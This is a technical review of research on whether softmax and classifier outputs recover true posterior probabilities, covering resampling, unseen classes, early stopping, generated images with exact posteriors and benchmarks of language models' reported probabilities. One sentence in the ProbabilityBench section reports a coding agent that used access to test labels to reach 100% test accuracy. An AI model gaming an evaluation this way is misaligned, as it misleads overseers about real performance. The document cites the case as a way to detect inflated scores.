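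*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) tested random forests and another tree method on five real data sets. Expected calibration error averaged 0.052 without rebalancing, 0.058 with class weights and 0.064 with random oversampling. Liu concludes that the harm comes from altering the data and not from reweighting the loss. That can't be right in general, because random oversampling and class weights give losses with the same minimum. A possible reason the weights had little effect here is that a random forest does not simply minimise the weighted loss. The forests in this experiment could keep splitting their training data until each final group held only one class, and giving that class more weight leaves the group at 100%. The result is therefore no evidence that class weights won't distort a softmax network's outputs.

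Undersampling was far more harmful, most of all on a data set where only 1.4% of cases were positive and the calibration error rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the training set having only about 50 cases, because a control model trained on a balanced sample of the same size had nearly the same error. But because the control sample was also balanced, the comparison can't separate the effect of sample size from that of balancing. The wrong prior alone would produce roughly this result, an average output near 0.4 for an event with a frequency of 1.4%.

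The most popular form of oversampling, SMOTE, creates new examples of the rare class at random points on the lines between existing ones. This changes p(x|y) as well as the prior, because the new examples fall only between real cases. Liu found that the formula for changed priors corrected the probabilities after undersampling but not after SMOTE. A correction fitted to labelled data did work, reducing the average calibration error from 0.061 to 0.021. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also found that SMOTE made predictions too extreme, which a change of prior alone would not do. According to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of the method, research on ten clinical data sets with more than 600,000 patients found consistently worse calibration after SMOTE and random resampling, and no systematic gain in separating the classes.

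Giving more weight in training to the mistakes that matter most can produce worse results, even on the weighted loss, than training without weights and adjusting the outputs afterwards. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, compared the two methods on chest X-rays, weighting cases of pneumonia 99 to 1. The network trained without weights did better on the weighted loss at every stage of training and in every run. They found the same overall pattern with transformers on CIFAR images. They attribute it to the weights pushing most outputs close to 1, which leaves less to gain from telling cases apart. With weights of 99 to 1, true probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 lead to outputs of 0.990 and 0.999.

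### A class that is missing from training

A class with no training examples has a training prior of zero. The correction for changed priors can't recover its posterior probability, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

Let s mean that an input belongs to one of the seen classes, the ones with training examples. The process that produces the training set is then the original process restricted to s, and the proof for cross-entropy gives its posterior:

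p(k|x,s) = p(x|k) p(k) / Σ_j p(x|j) p(j), with the sum over seen classes only

The seen-class posterior is p(k|x,s), where s is the event that the input x comes from a seen class. For any seen class k, the posterior over all classes is p(k|x) = p(k|x,s) p(s|x), so the two are equal only where x is certain to come from a seen class.

Nakjai and colleagues tested which of these two posteriors a softmax network learns. They call the seen-class interpretation "Latent Cognizance" and contrast it with the conventional reading of a softmax output as p(y|x). Their data had four two-dimensional Gaussian classes with a standard deviation of 3 in each direction, centred at (0, 0) for C0, (9, 6) for C1, (0, 12) for C2 and (4.5, 6) for C3. They left C3 out of training, so the network had three outputs.

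The experiment used five sets of priors. The prior of C3 ranged from 0.10 to 0.94, and the other three classes shared the rest equally. For each set, Nakjai and colleagues drew about 1,500 training points and 500 test points, all from the three seen classes, and trained a new network with cross-entropy for 40 passes through the data. Each network had one hidden layer of 16 ReLU units. Test accuracy was between 93% and 95%. They calculated the mean squared error of the outputs against each posterior.

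| Prior of the unseen class | Error against the posterior over all four classes | Error against the seen-class posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0044 | 0.0017 |
| 0.40 | 0.0299 | 0.0009 |
| 0.70 | 0.0748 | 0.0017 |
| 0.91 | 0.1424 | 0.0010 |
| 0.94 | 0.1876 | 0.0008 |

The root-mean-square difference between the outputs and the seen-class posterior was 0.03 to 0.04, while the difference from the posterior over all classes grew from 0.07 to 0.43. The errors against the all-class posterior were largest for C1, whose centre is closest to that of the missing class.

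The two posteriors differ greatly at the centre of C3, (4.5, 6). For simplicity, this calculation uses continuous densities instead of the rounded data. The densities of C0, C1, C2 and C3 at that point are in the ratio 0.044 : 0.325 : 0.044 : 1. Multiplying them by priors of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 gives 0.0044, 0.0325, 0.0044 and 0.7. The probability of C1 is therefore 0.0325/0.7413, or 0.04, over all four classes, and 0.0325/0.0413, or 0.79, over the seen classes C0, C1 and C2.

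This point is fairly close to the training data. The combined density of the seen classes there is about 41% of their combined density at the centre of C0, and a training set of 1,500 would have three or four points in the unit square around it. More data from the same three classes would only bring the output closer to 0.79.

### What the experiment adds to the theorem

Because C0, C1 and C2 always have equal shares, the training distribution is the same for all five sets of priors. The experiment therefore in effect trains the same kind of network five times on fresh samples from one distribution. The small differences in the right-hand column come from the random samples and starting weights. The steep rise in the other column comes from changes in the posterior over all four classes, which the training data do not reflect. At (4.5, 6) the correct probability of C1 over all classes is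 0.44 when the prior of C3 is 0.10, and 0.007 when it is 0.94. No training method could have produced both values from the same training distribution.

Nakjai and colleagues correctly conclude that the seen-class posterior is the more accurate interpretation of a softmax output. The five close matches are useful evidence that a small network can learn this posterior from 1,500 points. But the result follows from the standard proof, which is about the process that produced the training examples. It is therefore consistent with the theorem and contradicts only the careless reading that a softmax output covers classes the network never saw.

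They also say that the result explains why a low maximum softmax output is a poor sign of an unseen class. This is partly true. In this layout the maximum carries some information, because the seen-class posterior for C1 is 0.79 at the centre of C3, while the highest probability at the centre of C0 is 0.998. If the missing class were instead centred at (18, 12), on the far side of C1, the seen-class posterior for C1 at that point would be 0.99999. Whether the maximum output falls for an unseen class depends on whether that class lies between the seen ones.

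### Recovering the missing probability from the logits

Nakjai and colleagues also suggest that the logits could reveal p(s|x), the probability that an input belongs to a seen class. They start from the similarity between the softmax and Bayes' rule, with exp(z_k) in the place of p(k,s|x). They infer that some function g of each logit is roughly proportional to p(k,s|x), so the sum of g(z_k) over the classes would be proportional to p(s|x).

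The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so adding 5 to all of a network's logits for one input and subtracting 2 from all of them for another would change neither its outputs nor its loss. If the network matches the seen-class posterior, exp(z_k) equals c(x) p(k,s|x), where c(x) can be any positive function of the input. The loss does nothing to make c(x) constant, so the sum of the exponentials need not be proportional to p(s|x).

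The five sets of priors lead to the same conclusion. At (4.5, 6), p(s|x) is 0.55 when the prior of C3 is 0.10 and 0.009 when it is 0.94. A network trained on the same examples has the same logits in both cases, so no function of the logits can return both values. Nor can such a function be proportional to p(s|x) in both cases, because the ratio of p(s|x) at the centre of C0 to p(s|x) at (4.5, 6) is 1.8 with the first prior and 38 with the second.

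A score could still be useful if it only ranked inputs by how familiar they are. Energy-based detection aims to do this, using −log Σ exp(z_k) to measure how unfamiliar an input is. If each logit were log p(x|k) + log p(k), Σ exp(z_k) would be the density of the input under the seen classes, up to a constant factor. Although the loss may leave the overall level of the logits open, training still has to settle on some level, and that level might be higher for familiar inputs. This idea has some practical support. Nakjai and colleagues report that earlier work on recognising hand signs, which tried several choices of g, succeeded in identifying signs from outside the training classes. Their simulation doesn't test the idea, because all its test points came from seen classes.

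In one simple case, we can work out the level of the logits after training. The derivatives of cross-entropy with respect to the logits, q_k minus the target, always sum to zero over the classes. If the weights and constants of the last layer start at zero, ordinary gradient descent therefore keeps the sum of the logits at zero for every input. The score log Σ exp(z_k) then equals minus the average of log q_k over the classes, so it contains no information about the input beyond what the softmax outputs already contain.

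A single-layer classifier can represent the exact posterior for the three seen classes in the experiment. If its logits sum to zero, its scores would be as follows.

| Input | Density under the seen classes, relative to the centre of C0 | log Σ exp(z_k) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the centre of C0 | 1 | 4.8 |
| (4.5, 6), the centre of C3 | 0.41 | 1.6 |
| (18, 12), beyond C1 | 0.0015 | 10.3 |

The score correctly ranks the centre of C3 as less familiar than the centre of C0. But it ranks (18, 12) as the most familiar of the three, although the training data are hundreds of times sparser there. Networks with hidden layers or other starting weights can behave differently, and the features they learn may respond more strongly to familiar inputs. Whether an energy score works therefore depends on the network and the data, and has to be checked in each case.

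A more direct solution is to add a loss term that depends on the level of the logits, such as one that rewards a high level on training images and a low level on unrelated images. The level is then no longer arbitrary, but it depends on which unrelated images the programmer chose. With even a modest number of real examples of the missing class, it's better to give that class its own output. Its training prior is then above zero, so the correction for changed priors can adjust it to the class's frequency in use.

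## Real images with simulated outcomes

The simulations so far use simulated inputs and labels. An intermediate design uses real photographs as inputs and simulates only the labels. The network then has to process thousands of pixels, while the tester still knows the probabilities that produced the labels.

*Deep Probability Estimation* simulates outcomes for UTKFace, a collection of face photographs labeled with each person's age. The researchers used five formulas to turn age into the risk of an imaginary disease. For each formula, they decided at random, with that probability, whether each person had the disease. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on 16,641 photographs and their yes-or-no outcomes, without the ages or the risks. They used another 4,738 photographs for validation and 2,329 for testing.

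| Scenario | Risk at age z | Age 10 | Age 25 | Age 45 | Age 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | z/100 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Sigmoid | 1/[1 + exp(−25(z/100 − 0.29))] | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Skewed | z/250 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Centered | 0.35 + z/300 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Discrete | 0.1, plus 0.2 for each of 20, 40, 60 and 80 that z exceeds | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

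Three of the formulas imitate real problems. Linear resembles weather forecasting, Skewed resembles predicting rare events such as car crashes, and Centered resembles predicting whether cancer patients survive.

### Outputs that collapse to 0 or 1

When the network was trained with cross-entropy on a fixed set of outcomes, its probabilities were fairly well calibrated early in training. Later it memorised the outcomes, and its outputs for new faces collapsed to values near 0 or 1. This happened even in the Discrete scenario, where no one's risk is below 0.1 or above 0.9.

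Early stopping limits the damage by keeping the version of the network with the lowest cross-entropy on the validation photographs. The collapse didn't occur when the researchers redrew the outcomes from the set risks every epoch, which suggests that the fixed outcomes caused it.

The paper compared early stopping with eight existing methods. Three adjust the outputs of the early-stopped network. One of these, Platt scaling, multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another, both fitted to the validation data. Two others average several sets of predictions, such as those of five separately trained networks (an ensemble). The remaining three change the training loss.

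The researchers also proposed a method called Calibrated Probability Estimation (CaPE). It continues training the early-stopped network, alternating between two losses. One is the usual cross-entropy, and the other replaces each person's outcome with the disease rate among training faces with similar outputs. If 100 faces have outputs near 0.80 and 65 of those people have the disease, the target for each is about 0.65. CaPE's two versions differ in how they pick the similar faces.

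The next table gives the mean squared error between the outputs and the set risks, in hundredths. (The figures for redrawn outcomes come from the paper's appendix. Its main table repeats 4.21 across the last three scenarios in that row, which is evidently a copying error.)

| Method | Linear | Sigmoid | Centered | Skewed | Discrete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 4.21 | 6.16 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 2.24 |
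| Platt scaling | 2.48 | 5.78 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 2.06 |
| Ensemble of five | 1.90 | 5.86 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 1.97 |
| CaPE (kernel version) | 1.74 | 5.16 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.84 |
| Outcomes redrawn each epoch | 1.14 | 5.34 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 1.52 |

In the Linear scenario, the root-mean-square error was 0.21 with early stopping, 0.13 with CaPE and 0.11 with redrawn outcomes. Redrawing isn't possible with real data, so the researchers treat it as a best case. CaPE did about as well as the best case in the Sigmoid scenario, but its error was nearly twice the best case's in the Centered and Skewed scenarios.

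### The risk given a face

The set risk depends on the person's exact age, which a photograph doesn't fully reveal, so it differs slightly from the true posterior given the photograph. Suppose a face could equally well belong to someone aged 30, 40 or 50. In the Linear scenario, the probability of disease given the photograph is 0.40, the average of the three risks. A network that outputs 0.40 is exactly right, but its mean squared error against the set risks is 0.0067.

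In general, if q is the output and r is the set risk,

average (q − r)² = average [q − p(disease|face)]² + average variance of r given the face

The last term doesn't depend on the network, so no method can reduce it. The paper doesn't estimate it. If the standard deviation of a person's age given their photograph were typically 6 years, the term would be 0.36 hundredths in the Linear scenario, about a third of the error that remained with redrawn outcomes.

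The irreducible error would be far larger in the Sigmoid scenario, where risk rises steeply around age 29. For a face with an expected age of 29 and the same standard deviation, it is about 0.07. This probably explains why every method had its largest error in that scenario, and why redrawing the outcomes gave no advantage over CaPE.

The extra term is the same for every method, so it doesn't change how they rank by expected squared error. It does affect the paper's KL divergence, which is taken from the output to the set risk. For a given face, the output that minimizes this divergence on average has log-odds equal to the average log-odds of the possible risks. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, the posterior is 0.30, but the average divergence is lowest at an output of 0.25.

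The researchers also ran a version with much less of this problem. They assigned the ten classes of CIFAR-10 probabilities of 0, 0.1 and so on up to 0.9, then used the probability of each photograph's class to draw a yes-or-no label for it. A photograph nearly always shows clearly which class it belongs to, so the assigned probability is almost the same as the posterior. The mean squared error was still 0.0297 with early stopping and about 0.025 with CaPE, which correspond to typical errors of about 0.17 and 0.16. Most of that error must therefore come from the networks.

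### Which measures tracked the error

Known risks also let researchers check the measures used when risks are unknown. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the output and the 0–1 outcome. In *Deep Probability Estimation*, it was closely correlated with the squared error measured against the known risks. Expected calibration error was not, and neither was AUC, the chance that a random positive case gets a higher output than a random negative one.

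This agrees with the earlier result for squared error. The expected Brier score is the average of (q − r)² plus the average of r(1 − r), and the second term is the same for every method. Expected calibration error has no such link to the true error. In the Sigmoid scenario, redrawn outcomes gave the lowest true error of three methods but the highest expected calibration error, at 0.064, compared with 0.062 for early stopping and 0.035 for Platt scaling.

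By the same equation, subtracting the true error from the Brier score leaves the average of r(1 − r), which was about 0.178 in the Linear scenario and 0.107 in the Skewed one. Because both averages depend on the same ages, together they imply an average age of about 33 with a standard deviation of roughly 20 years. With those ages, a network that ignored the photograph and always reported the average risk would have an error of about 4 hundredths in the Linear scenario and 0.5 hundredths in the Centered one. The early-stopped networks did no better, with errors of 4.21 and 0.48 hundredths.

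The early-stopped network in the Linear scenario had still learned something about age. Two measures of its miscalibration were both about 0.12, even though one of them lets errors in opposite directions cancel, so nearly all the network's errors must have been in the same direction. A constant shift of 0.12 adds about 0.014 to the squared error, which is most of what Platt scaling removed.

### Why fixed labels cause the collapse

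*Deep Probability Estimation* includes a theorem showing that the collapse also happens in a much simpler model. Each input is a vector of d independent Gaussian measurements, and the log-odds of the label are a weighted sum of them. Logistic regression, which has the same form as the true probabilities, learns the weights from n examples by gradient descent on cross-entropy. When d and n are large, the mean squared error from the true probabilities falls at first. But if d/n is above a certain threshold, the outputs eventually become 0 or 1 for practically every input.

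With enough measurements per example, some weighted sum of them will be positive for every training example labelled 1 and negative for every one labelled 0, even though the labels are partly random. Multiplying the weights by any constant greater than 1 then lowers the training loss. If an example's correct label has log-odds of 1, its loss is 0.31 nats. Multiplying the weights by 5 reduces this to 0.007, and by 10 to 0.00005. No finite weights minimize the loss, so gradient descent keeps increasing them, and the log-odds for new inputs also grow without limit.

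An illustration of this used 500 examples and 500 measurements, but only one measurement affected the label. The outputs first moved toward the true probabilities, then collapsed. When the labels were redrawn, the outputs converged to the true probabilities.

More examples per measurement prevent the collapse but only reduce the overconfidence. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) studies the same model with many more examples than measurements. It proves that logistic regression without a penalty on the weights is overconfident at every output above one half, by an amount roughly proportional to d/n, the ratio of measurements to examples. Simulations with 100 measurements and between 400 and 10,000 examples closely matched the theory.

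Part of the reason is that the learned weights never point in exactly the right direction. Suppose the true and learned weight vectors both have length 2 and are 30 degrees apart. When the learned model outputs 0.90, its log-odds are 2.20. The true log-odds for such inputs average 1.90 and vary with a standard deviation of 1, because they also depend on a combination of measurements that the learned model ignores. Averaging over this variation gives a true frequency of 0.83. The learned weights would have to be shorter than the true ones to make up for the error in direction, and fitting without a penalty doesn't shorten them enough.

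Bai and colleagues also show that overconfidence isn't inevitable. When they replaced the logistic function with a specially constructed curve, the model was underconfident, but only for outputs between about 0.50 and 0.51.

### When to stop

The theorem about the collapse shows that stopping early can help, but not how close the outputs can get to the true probabilities. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result for logistic regression with at least as many measurements as examples and noisy labels. If gradient descent stops at the right time, the model's outputs converge to the true probabilities as the number of examples grows. Without stopping, the expected log loss is unbounded and the squared error from the true probabilities doesn't go to zero.

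In one version of the result, gradient descent stops as soon as the training loss falls to the level that the true weights would achieve. The proof bounds the excess loss at that point but doesn't show that it is the best time to stop. The rule can't be used in practice because it requires the true weights. Wu and colleagues also prove that stopping early resembles penalising large weights. For any stopping time, there is a penalty whose solution differs from the early-stopped weights by at most 45 degrees in direction and by a factor of at most about 3.4 in length.

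In practice, people stop training when the validation loss is lowest. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) argues that this is a compromise between calibration error, the part of the loss that adjusting the outputs later could remove, and refinement error, the part that would remain. The two can be lowest at different points in training, so the paper recommends stopping when refinement error is lowest and calibrating afterwards. In one example from a mathematical model of logistic regression, this lowered the final cross-entropy by 2%. The face experiment fits this account, since Platt scaling removed two fifths of the early-stopped network's error in the Linear scenario.

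### Images with exact posteriors

The mismatch between set risk and posterior disappears if the label depends only on the image. To arrange this with real images, Bai and colleagues fitted a single-layer softmax classifier to the pixels of 25,000 photographs from five CIFAR-10 classes, then drew new labels from its outputs. The classifier's outputs are the exact posterior for these new labels, regardless of how well they predict the original classes. A second classifier of the same form, trained on the new labels, was overconfident, and more so than one trained on the original labels. They measured this by grouping predictions into bins, although they could have compared each photograph's prediction directly with its true posterior. The design's drawback is an unrealistically simple posterior, whose logits are weighted sums of pixel values.

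Another approach is to generate the images too, using a model whose densities can be computed, such as a normalizing flow. This is a network that turns Gaussian noise z into an image x through reversible steps. To find an image's density, one runs the steps backwards, takes the Gaussian density of the resulting z and corrects for how much the steps stretch or compress the space around it. Given a density for each class, Bayes' rule yields the exact posterior for every generated image.

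*Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (Theisen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses one flow for all classes, with a different Gaussian centre for each class and a shared covariance matrix. The correction for stretching is then the same for every class and cancels in Bayes' rule, so the posterior for an image is the posterior for its z. Because the covariances are equal, the logits are linear in z, as in the earlier example. The relation between the pixels and the posterior can still be very complicated. Widening the Gaussians makes the classes overlap more, so the tester can choose how hard the problem is.

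The researchers trained networks on 60,000 generated images resembling handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The networks' error rates came close to the Bayes error, the lowest possible error rate, when the classes overlapped little, and the gap grew as the overlap increased. Calculating the Bayes error took so much memory that the researchers were limited to images of 32 by 32 pixels. They compared only error rates, so their results don't show whether the softmax outputs matched the posteriors.

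The exact posterior also applies to the generator's images, not to real photographs. For CIFAR-10, the flow's Bayes error was 2.5%, but the best classifier at the time had a 0.3% error rate on the real photographs. Except by chance, no classifier can have an error rate below the Bayes error of the process that produced its data, so the flow's process must differ from the real one. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) shows a similar contradiction, in which an estimate of the Bayes error based on probabilities attached to individual examples was higher than a vision transformer's test error.

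Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared outputs with exact posteriors in *Beyond the Loss Curve*. They trained a separate flow, of a more recent kind, for each class. One set of flows, trained on the AFHQ collection of animal photographs, generated images of cats, dogs and wild animals at 256 by 256 pixels. The table gives the average KL divergence, in nats, from the generator's posterior to the output for two networks.

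| Network | 100 training images | 1,000 images | 5,000 images | 10,000 images | 40,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.160 | 0.090 | 0.058 | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| Vision transformer | 0.131 | 0.141 | 0.099 | 0.117 | 0.117 |

ResNet-18 kept getting closer to the posterior, while the vision transformer, which was not pretrained on other images, hardly improved. Much of this difference does not show up in accuracy. With 50,000 generated images, ResNet-18 reached 97.7% and the vision transformer 97.0%, compared with a best possible accuracy of 99.8%.

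Khorasani and colleagues conclude that the KL divergence keeps falling after the total loss has levelled off, so stopping when the validation loss flattens may end training too soon. Their figures don't support this well. The expected loss is the entropy of the posterior plus the KL divergence, and the entropy is fixed, so the expected loss and the KL divergence must fall by the same amount. The entropy is also only 0.012 nats here, less than half the smallest KL divergence in the table, so adding it would hardly obscure an improvement in the KL divergence. The table compares networks trained on different amounts of data, so it provides little evidence about when to stop training any one of them.

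The paper also smooths the AFHQ posteriors with a temperature of 500, so they are no longer the posteriors of the process that generated the images. Before smoothing, nearly every posterior is 0 or 1, because the log density of a large image can easily differ by hundreds or thousands of nats between two classes. If smoothing means dividing the log densities by 500, as is usual, a difference of 1,000 nats becomes a difference of 2, and the probability of the more likely class falls from practically 1 to 0.88. The outputs of a network that learned the class labels perfectly would move away from the smoothed values, so the KL divergences in the table can't all count as failures to learn the posterior.

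Smoothing also complicates an experiment in which networks were trained directly on the posteriors. These networks were more accurate than networks trained on single labels at four of five data sizes, by up to about one percentage point. In principle, training on exact posteriors has the same effect as averaging over endlessly redrawn labels. But each single label was the most probable class, not a random draw, so the gain doesn't measure how much random labels reduce accuracy.

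The same paper's test on generated 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet images used no smoothing. The average entropy was 0.10 nats and the Bayes error was 4.0%. But the networks had at most 45,000 training images for 1,000 classes, or about 45 per class. According to the fitted trend for ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, increasing the training set from 100 images to 45,000 lowered the KL divergence by only about 11%. These posteriors are a better standard of comparison than the smoothed ones, but the networks had too little data to show how closely a well-trained classifier can match them.

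## Text and sequence models scored against exact probabilities

As with photographs, it is usually impossible to calculate how probable a particular text was. ProbabilityBench, which Dai and colleagues published in October 2026, avoids this problem by starting from a small table of facts. A program draws the facts at random, applies a fixed rule to decide the outcome, and writes a short memo that states only some of them. All the randomness is in the table, so the probability of the outcome given the memo is a finite sum.

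### From hidden facts to a probability

A state is one complete set of facts. Each state has a known prior probability and determines both the memo and the outcome, so the likelihoods in Bayes' rule are all 0 or 1. The exact probability of a positive outcome given a memo is therefore the total prior probability of the states that produce both that memo and a positive outcome, divided by the total prior probability of all the states that produce that memo.

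The probability calculated from the visible facts is also correct for the text only under two conditions. First, the text must reveal nothing about the outcome beyond those facts. If the program wrote more hesitantly about papers with a hidden flaw, the hesitancy would be a clue that the calculation leaves out. Second, the text must preserve all the visible facts. If two levels of novelty shared a phrase, a reader couldn't tell which was meant, but the calculation would still use the exact level. Dai and colleagues meet both conditions by giving every value its own fixed phrase or number, so a program can recover the visible facts from the memo. This makes the memos read like completed forms. Freer prose written by a language model would have to meet the same conditions.

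In the peer-review world, each paper has eight qualities, such as novelty, technical validity and clarity, each at level 0, 1 or 2. Its score is a weighted sum of these levels, with small bonuses for two combinations. A hidden whole-number adjustment between −5 and 5 represents variation between reviewing committees. A paper without a serious validity flaw is accepted if its score plus the adjustment is at least 11.5.

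The adjustment is zero with probability 0.72, positive with probability 0.14 and negative with probability 0.14. When the memo shows all eight qualities, a paper with a score of 12 gets in unless the adjustment is negative, so its probability of getting in is 0.72 + 0.14 = 0.86. A paper with a score of 11 gets in only if the adjustment is positive, so its probability is 0.14.

One memo describes a theoretical paper with little novelty on a narrow problem. The paper's sound argument contributes 4.0 points, its strong evidence 3.6, its clear writing 2.2 and three middling qualities another 2.2. The total is 12, so the exact probability of acceptance is 0.86.

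If the argument had a limited concern instead of being sound, the score would fall to 10 and the probability of acceptance to 0.05. If the memo also left out the novelty, the reader would have to consider three possible scores: 10, 11.7 and 13.4, with probabilities 0.48, 0.27 and 0.25. The chances of acceptance at those scores are 0.05, 0.86 and 0.95, and their weighted average is 0.49. The correct probability for the same paper is therefore 0.05 when the memo includes the novelty and 0.49 when it doesn't.

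In the credit-risk world, the question is whether a company will default within a year. The company defaults if its cash generation, cash buffer, refinancing and a hidden adjustment add up to less than its debt service and the principal falling due. The hardest version hides the cash buffer and the principal. In one memo, a healthcare company has strong cash flow during a contraction but limited access to refinancing. The visible facts amount to 5.5 units of resources and 2 units of obligations. The hidden buffer adds 1, 3 or 5 units of resources, with probabilities 0.45, 0.27 and 0.28.

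| Principal due | Probability | Chance of default at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.48 |

The exact probability of default is 0.123, and 0.119 of it comes from the one-in-four chance that the principal due is 6.

The third world is called covert information transfer.

### What 16 models reported

Dai and colleagues compared eight generative language models, which wrote down a probability, with eight decision models. *TypedBench* (2026), a separate benchmark, calls decision models "System One" models and describes them as returning a probability distribution over candidate answers instead of text. The best known is Jev, from TypeSafe AI. Each model received 25 memos labelled with their outcomes, followed by a new memo, and each memo hid one quality or some other part of the relevant information. Each world had 300 test cases for each of three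 random seeds.

GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average KL divergence in the peer review world, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two. Decision models were much cheaper and took ten of the fourteen places on the cost-quality frontiers, which contain the models that no other model beat on both cost and accuracy. Dai and colleagues did not test whether the differences in ranking were statistically significant.

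More labelled examples did not always bring the models' probabilities closer to the exact ones. A separate test with 500 cases per seed varied the number of labelled memos given to Jev and GPT-5.6 Luna. In peer review, going from 0 to 50 examples lowered Jev's KL divergence from 0.248 to 0.203 nats but raised Luna's from 0.199 to 0.411. In credit risk, both models improved, Jev more than Luna. The effect of added examples on Luna varied considerably across worlds and seeds, so its peer-review result may not be typical.

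These figures are large. Reporting a probability of 0.56 when the truth is 0.86 gives a divergence of about 0.2 nats. A program that ignored the memo and always reported the overall acceptance rate, 0.241, would have a divergence of about 0.36 nats, because the entropy of the outcome is 0.55 nats without the memo and 0.19 nats with it. Luna's divergence with 50 examples was higher than that program's.

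However, part of each divergence was unavoidable, because the models did not know the weights or the threshold, and no reader could determine them from 25 memos. An ideal reader would average over all the rules compatible with the examples and report a posterior predictive probability, which generally differs from the exact one. Dai and colleagues do not estimate the size of this part.

The models only read the examples in the prompt, and their weights stayed fixed, so the experiment also doesn't test the proofs about cross-entropy. Poor results show that a model uses 25 examples poorly, which doesn't contradict any step of the proofs.

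The exact probabilities can also reveal inflated test scores. In one experiment, a coding agent with access to the test labels wrote a program that classified 100% of the credit-risk test cases correctly. Under the exact probabilities, the same decisions had an expected accuracy of 96.1%, below the best possible classifier's 97.5%.

Multicalibration error measures calibration within many overlapping groups. It produced the false alarm described earlier, in which the true probabilities appeared miscalibrated. In peer review, the groups were 53 subgroups plus the whole population, each divided into ten ranges of predictions. The estimated error of the true probabilities shrank as the sample grew but was positive at every sample size.

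### Reported probabilities and softmax outputs

The classes in a generative language model's softmax layer are tokens, the short pieces of text that could come next. When the model writes "0.86", the softmax has given each token in that string a probability, none of which has to be 0.86. A tester can instead ask a yes-or-no question, take the softmax outputs for the tokens "yes" and "no" at the first position of the answer, and rescale them to sum to one. The rescaled value for "yes" comes from the softmax, but ordinary training on text doesn't guarantee that it is the probability of the event.

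The two numbers can disagree sharply. In *Beyond Calibration: Do a Typed-Decision Model's Probabilities Obey the Probability Axioms?*, Li, He and Li (2026) compared Jev with Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model. They used 480 pairs of questions, each pair asking whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities of "yes" should sum to one.

| Source of the probability | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average of the sum minus 1 |
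|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | +0.054 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, softmax over the first token | 0.293 | −0.264 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written probability | 0.122 | +0.054 |

Qwen's first-token probabilities for a statement and its negation usually summed to less than one, and its written probabilities summed to slightly more than one. In 196 of the 480 pairs, the first-token softmax favoured "no" for both the statement and its negation. A softmax makes the probabilities of the answers to one question sum to one, but it doesn't constrain how they relate to the answers to another question. True posteriors would be consistent both within each question and across the pair, so this test can show that a model's outputs are not posteriors without knowing the correct probabilities. Passing it would prove little, since a model could pass by reporting 0.5 for everything.

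Jev also failed, but by a smaller margin. When Li, He and Li asked it about three mutually exclusive labels one at a time, its probabilities summed to 1.14 on average, above the maximum of 1. Jev's architecture is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether these probabilities are softmax outputs.

Jev's answers also depend on the type of question, and when its answers to the same item differ, at most one can be the posterior. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, wrote 365 test items from 92 problems whose text gives enough information to calculate the probability of a proposition, either directly or through counts or Bayes' rule. The mean absolute error was 0.08 when Jev gave a yes-or-no probability, 0.11 when it rated the truth of the proposition on a ten-level scale, and 0.24 when it chose between "True" and "False".

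Porcedda suggests that Jev has a hidden third option, "uncertain", whose probability disappears when it must choose between two. A curve based on this idea lowered the error of the true-or-false answers to 0.12. But a correction with fitted parameters can work without its story being right, and the corrected answers were still less accurate than the plain yes-or-no ones. (Porcedda reports an even better result when the answer is an interval. The intervals are 0.29 wide on average, which makes them easier to hit.)

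### Transformers trained on a known process

Training a sequence model on data from a known process allows a direct test of its softmax. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, call such a setting a "Bayesian wind tunnel". In their simplest task, a program draws a new random one-to-one mapping from a set of 20 symbols to itself for each sequence, so memorising earlier mappings does not help. The transformer sees some inputs with their outputs and must predict the output for a new input.

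In the exact posterior after k pairs, the 20 − k unused outputs are equally likely and the used ones have probability 0. After 15 pairs, for example, each of the five remaining outputs has probability 0.2.

This probability is a posterior predictive for the current mapping because it averages over all the mappings compatible with the pairs seen so far. It is also a true posterior, because the process that generates the sequences chooses the mapping at random and the pairs are part of the network's input. The proof for cross-entropy therefore applies directly, and the softmax output that minimises the loss is this average.

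A transformer with 2.7 million parameters came very close to the exact posterior. Over 2,000 new sequences, Agarwal and colleagues measured an average KL divergence of 0.00082 nats and an average total variation distance of 0.027. These figures are inconsistent if the distance is half the sum of the absolute errors, as usual, because Pinsker's inequality would then require a divergence of at least 0.0015 nats. They are compatible if the distance is the full sum. The paper also takes the divergence from the output to the posterior. This would be infinite if the softmax gave any used symbol a positive probability, because the posterior gives it zero, so the calculation presumably left those symbols out or set a floor. Neither problem changes the conclusion that the errors were small.

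The same loss and the same supply of fresh data were not enough for every network. The average error in the entropy of the predictions was 0.007 bits for a transformer in this comparison, but 1.85 bits for a plain feedforward network of matched size that received the whole sequence as one long input. The feedforward network barely learned to rule out outputs that had already been used.

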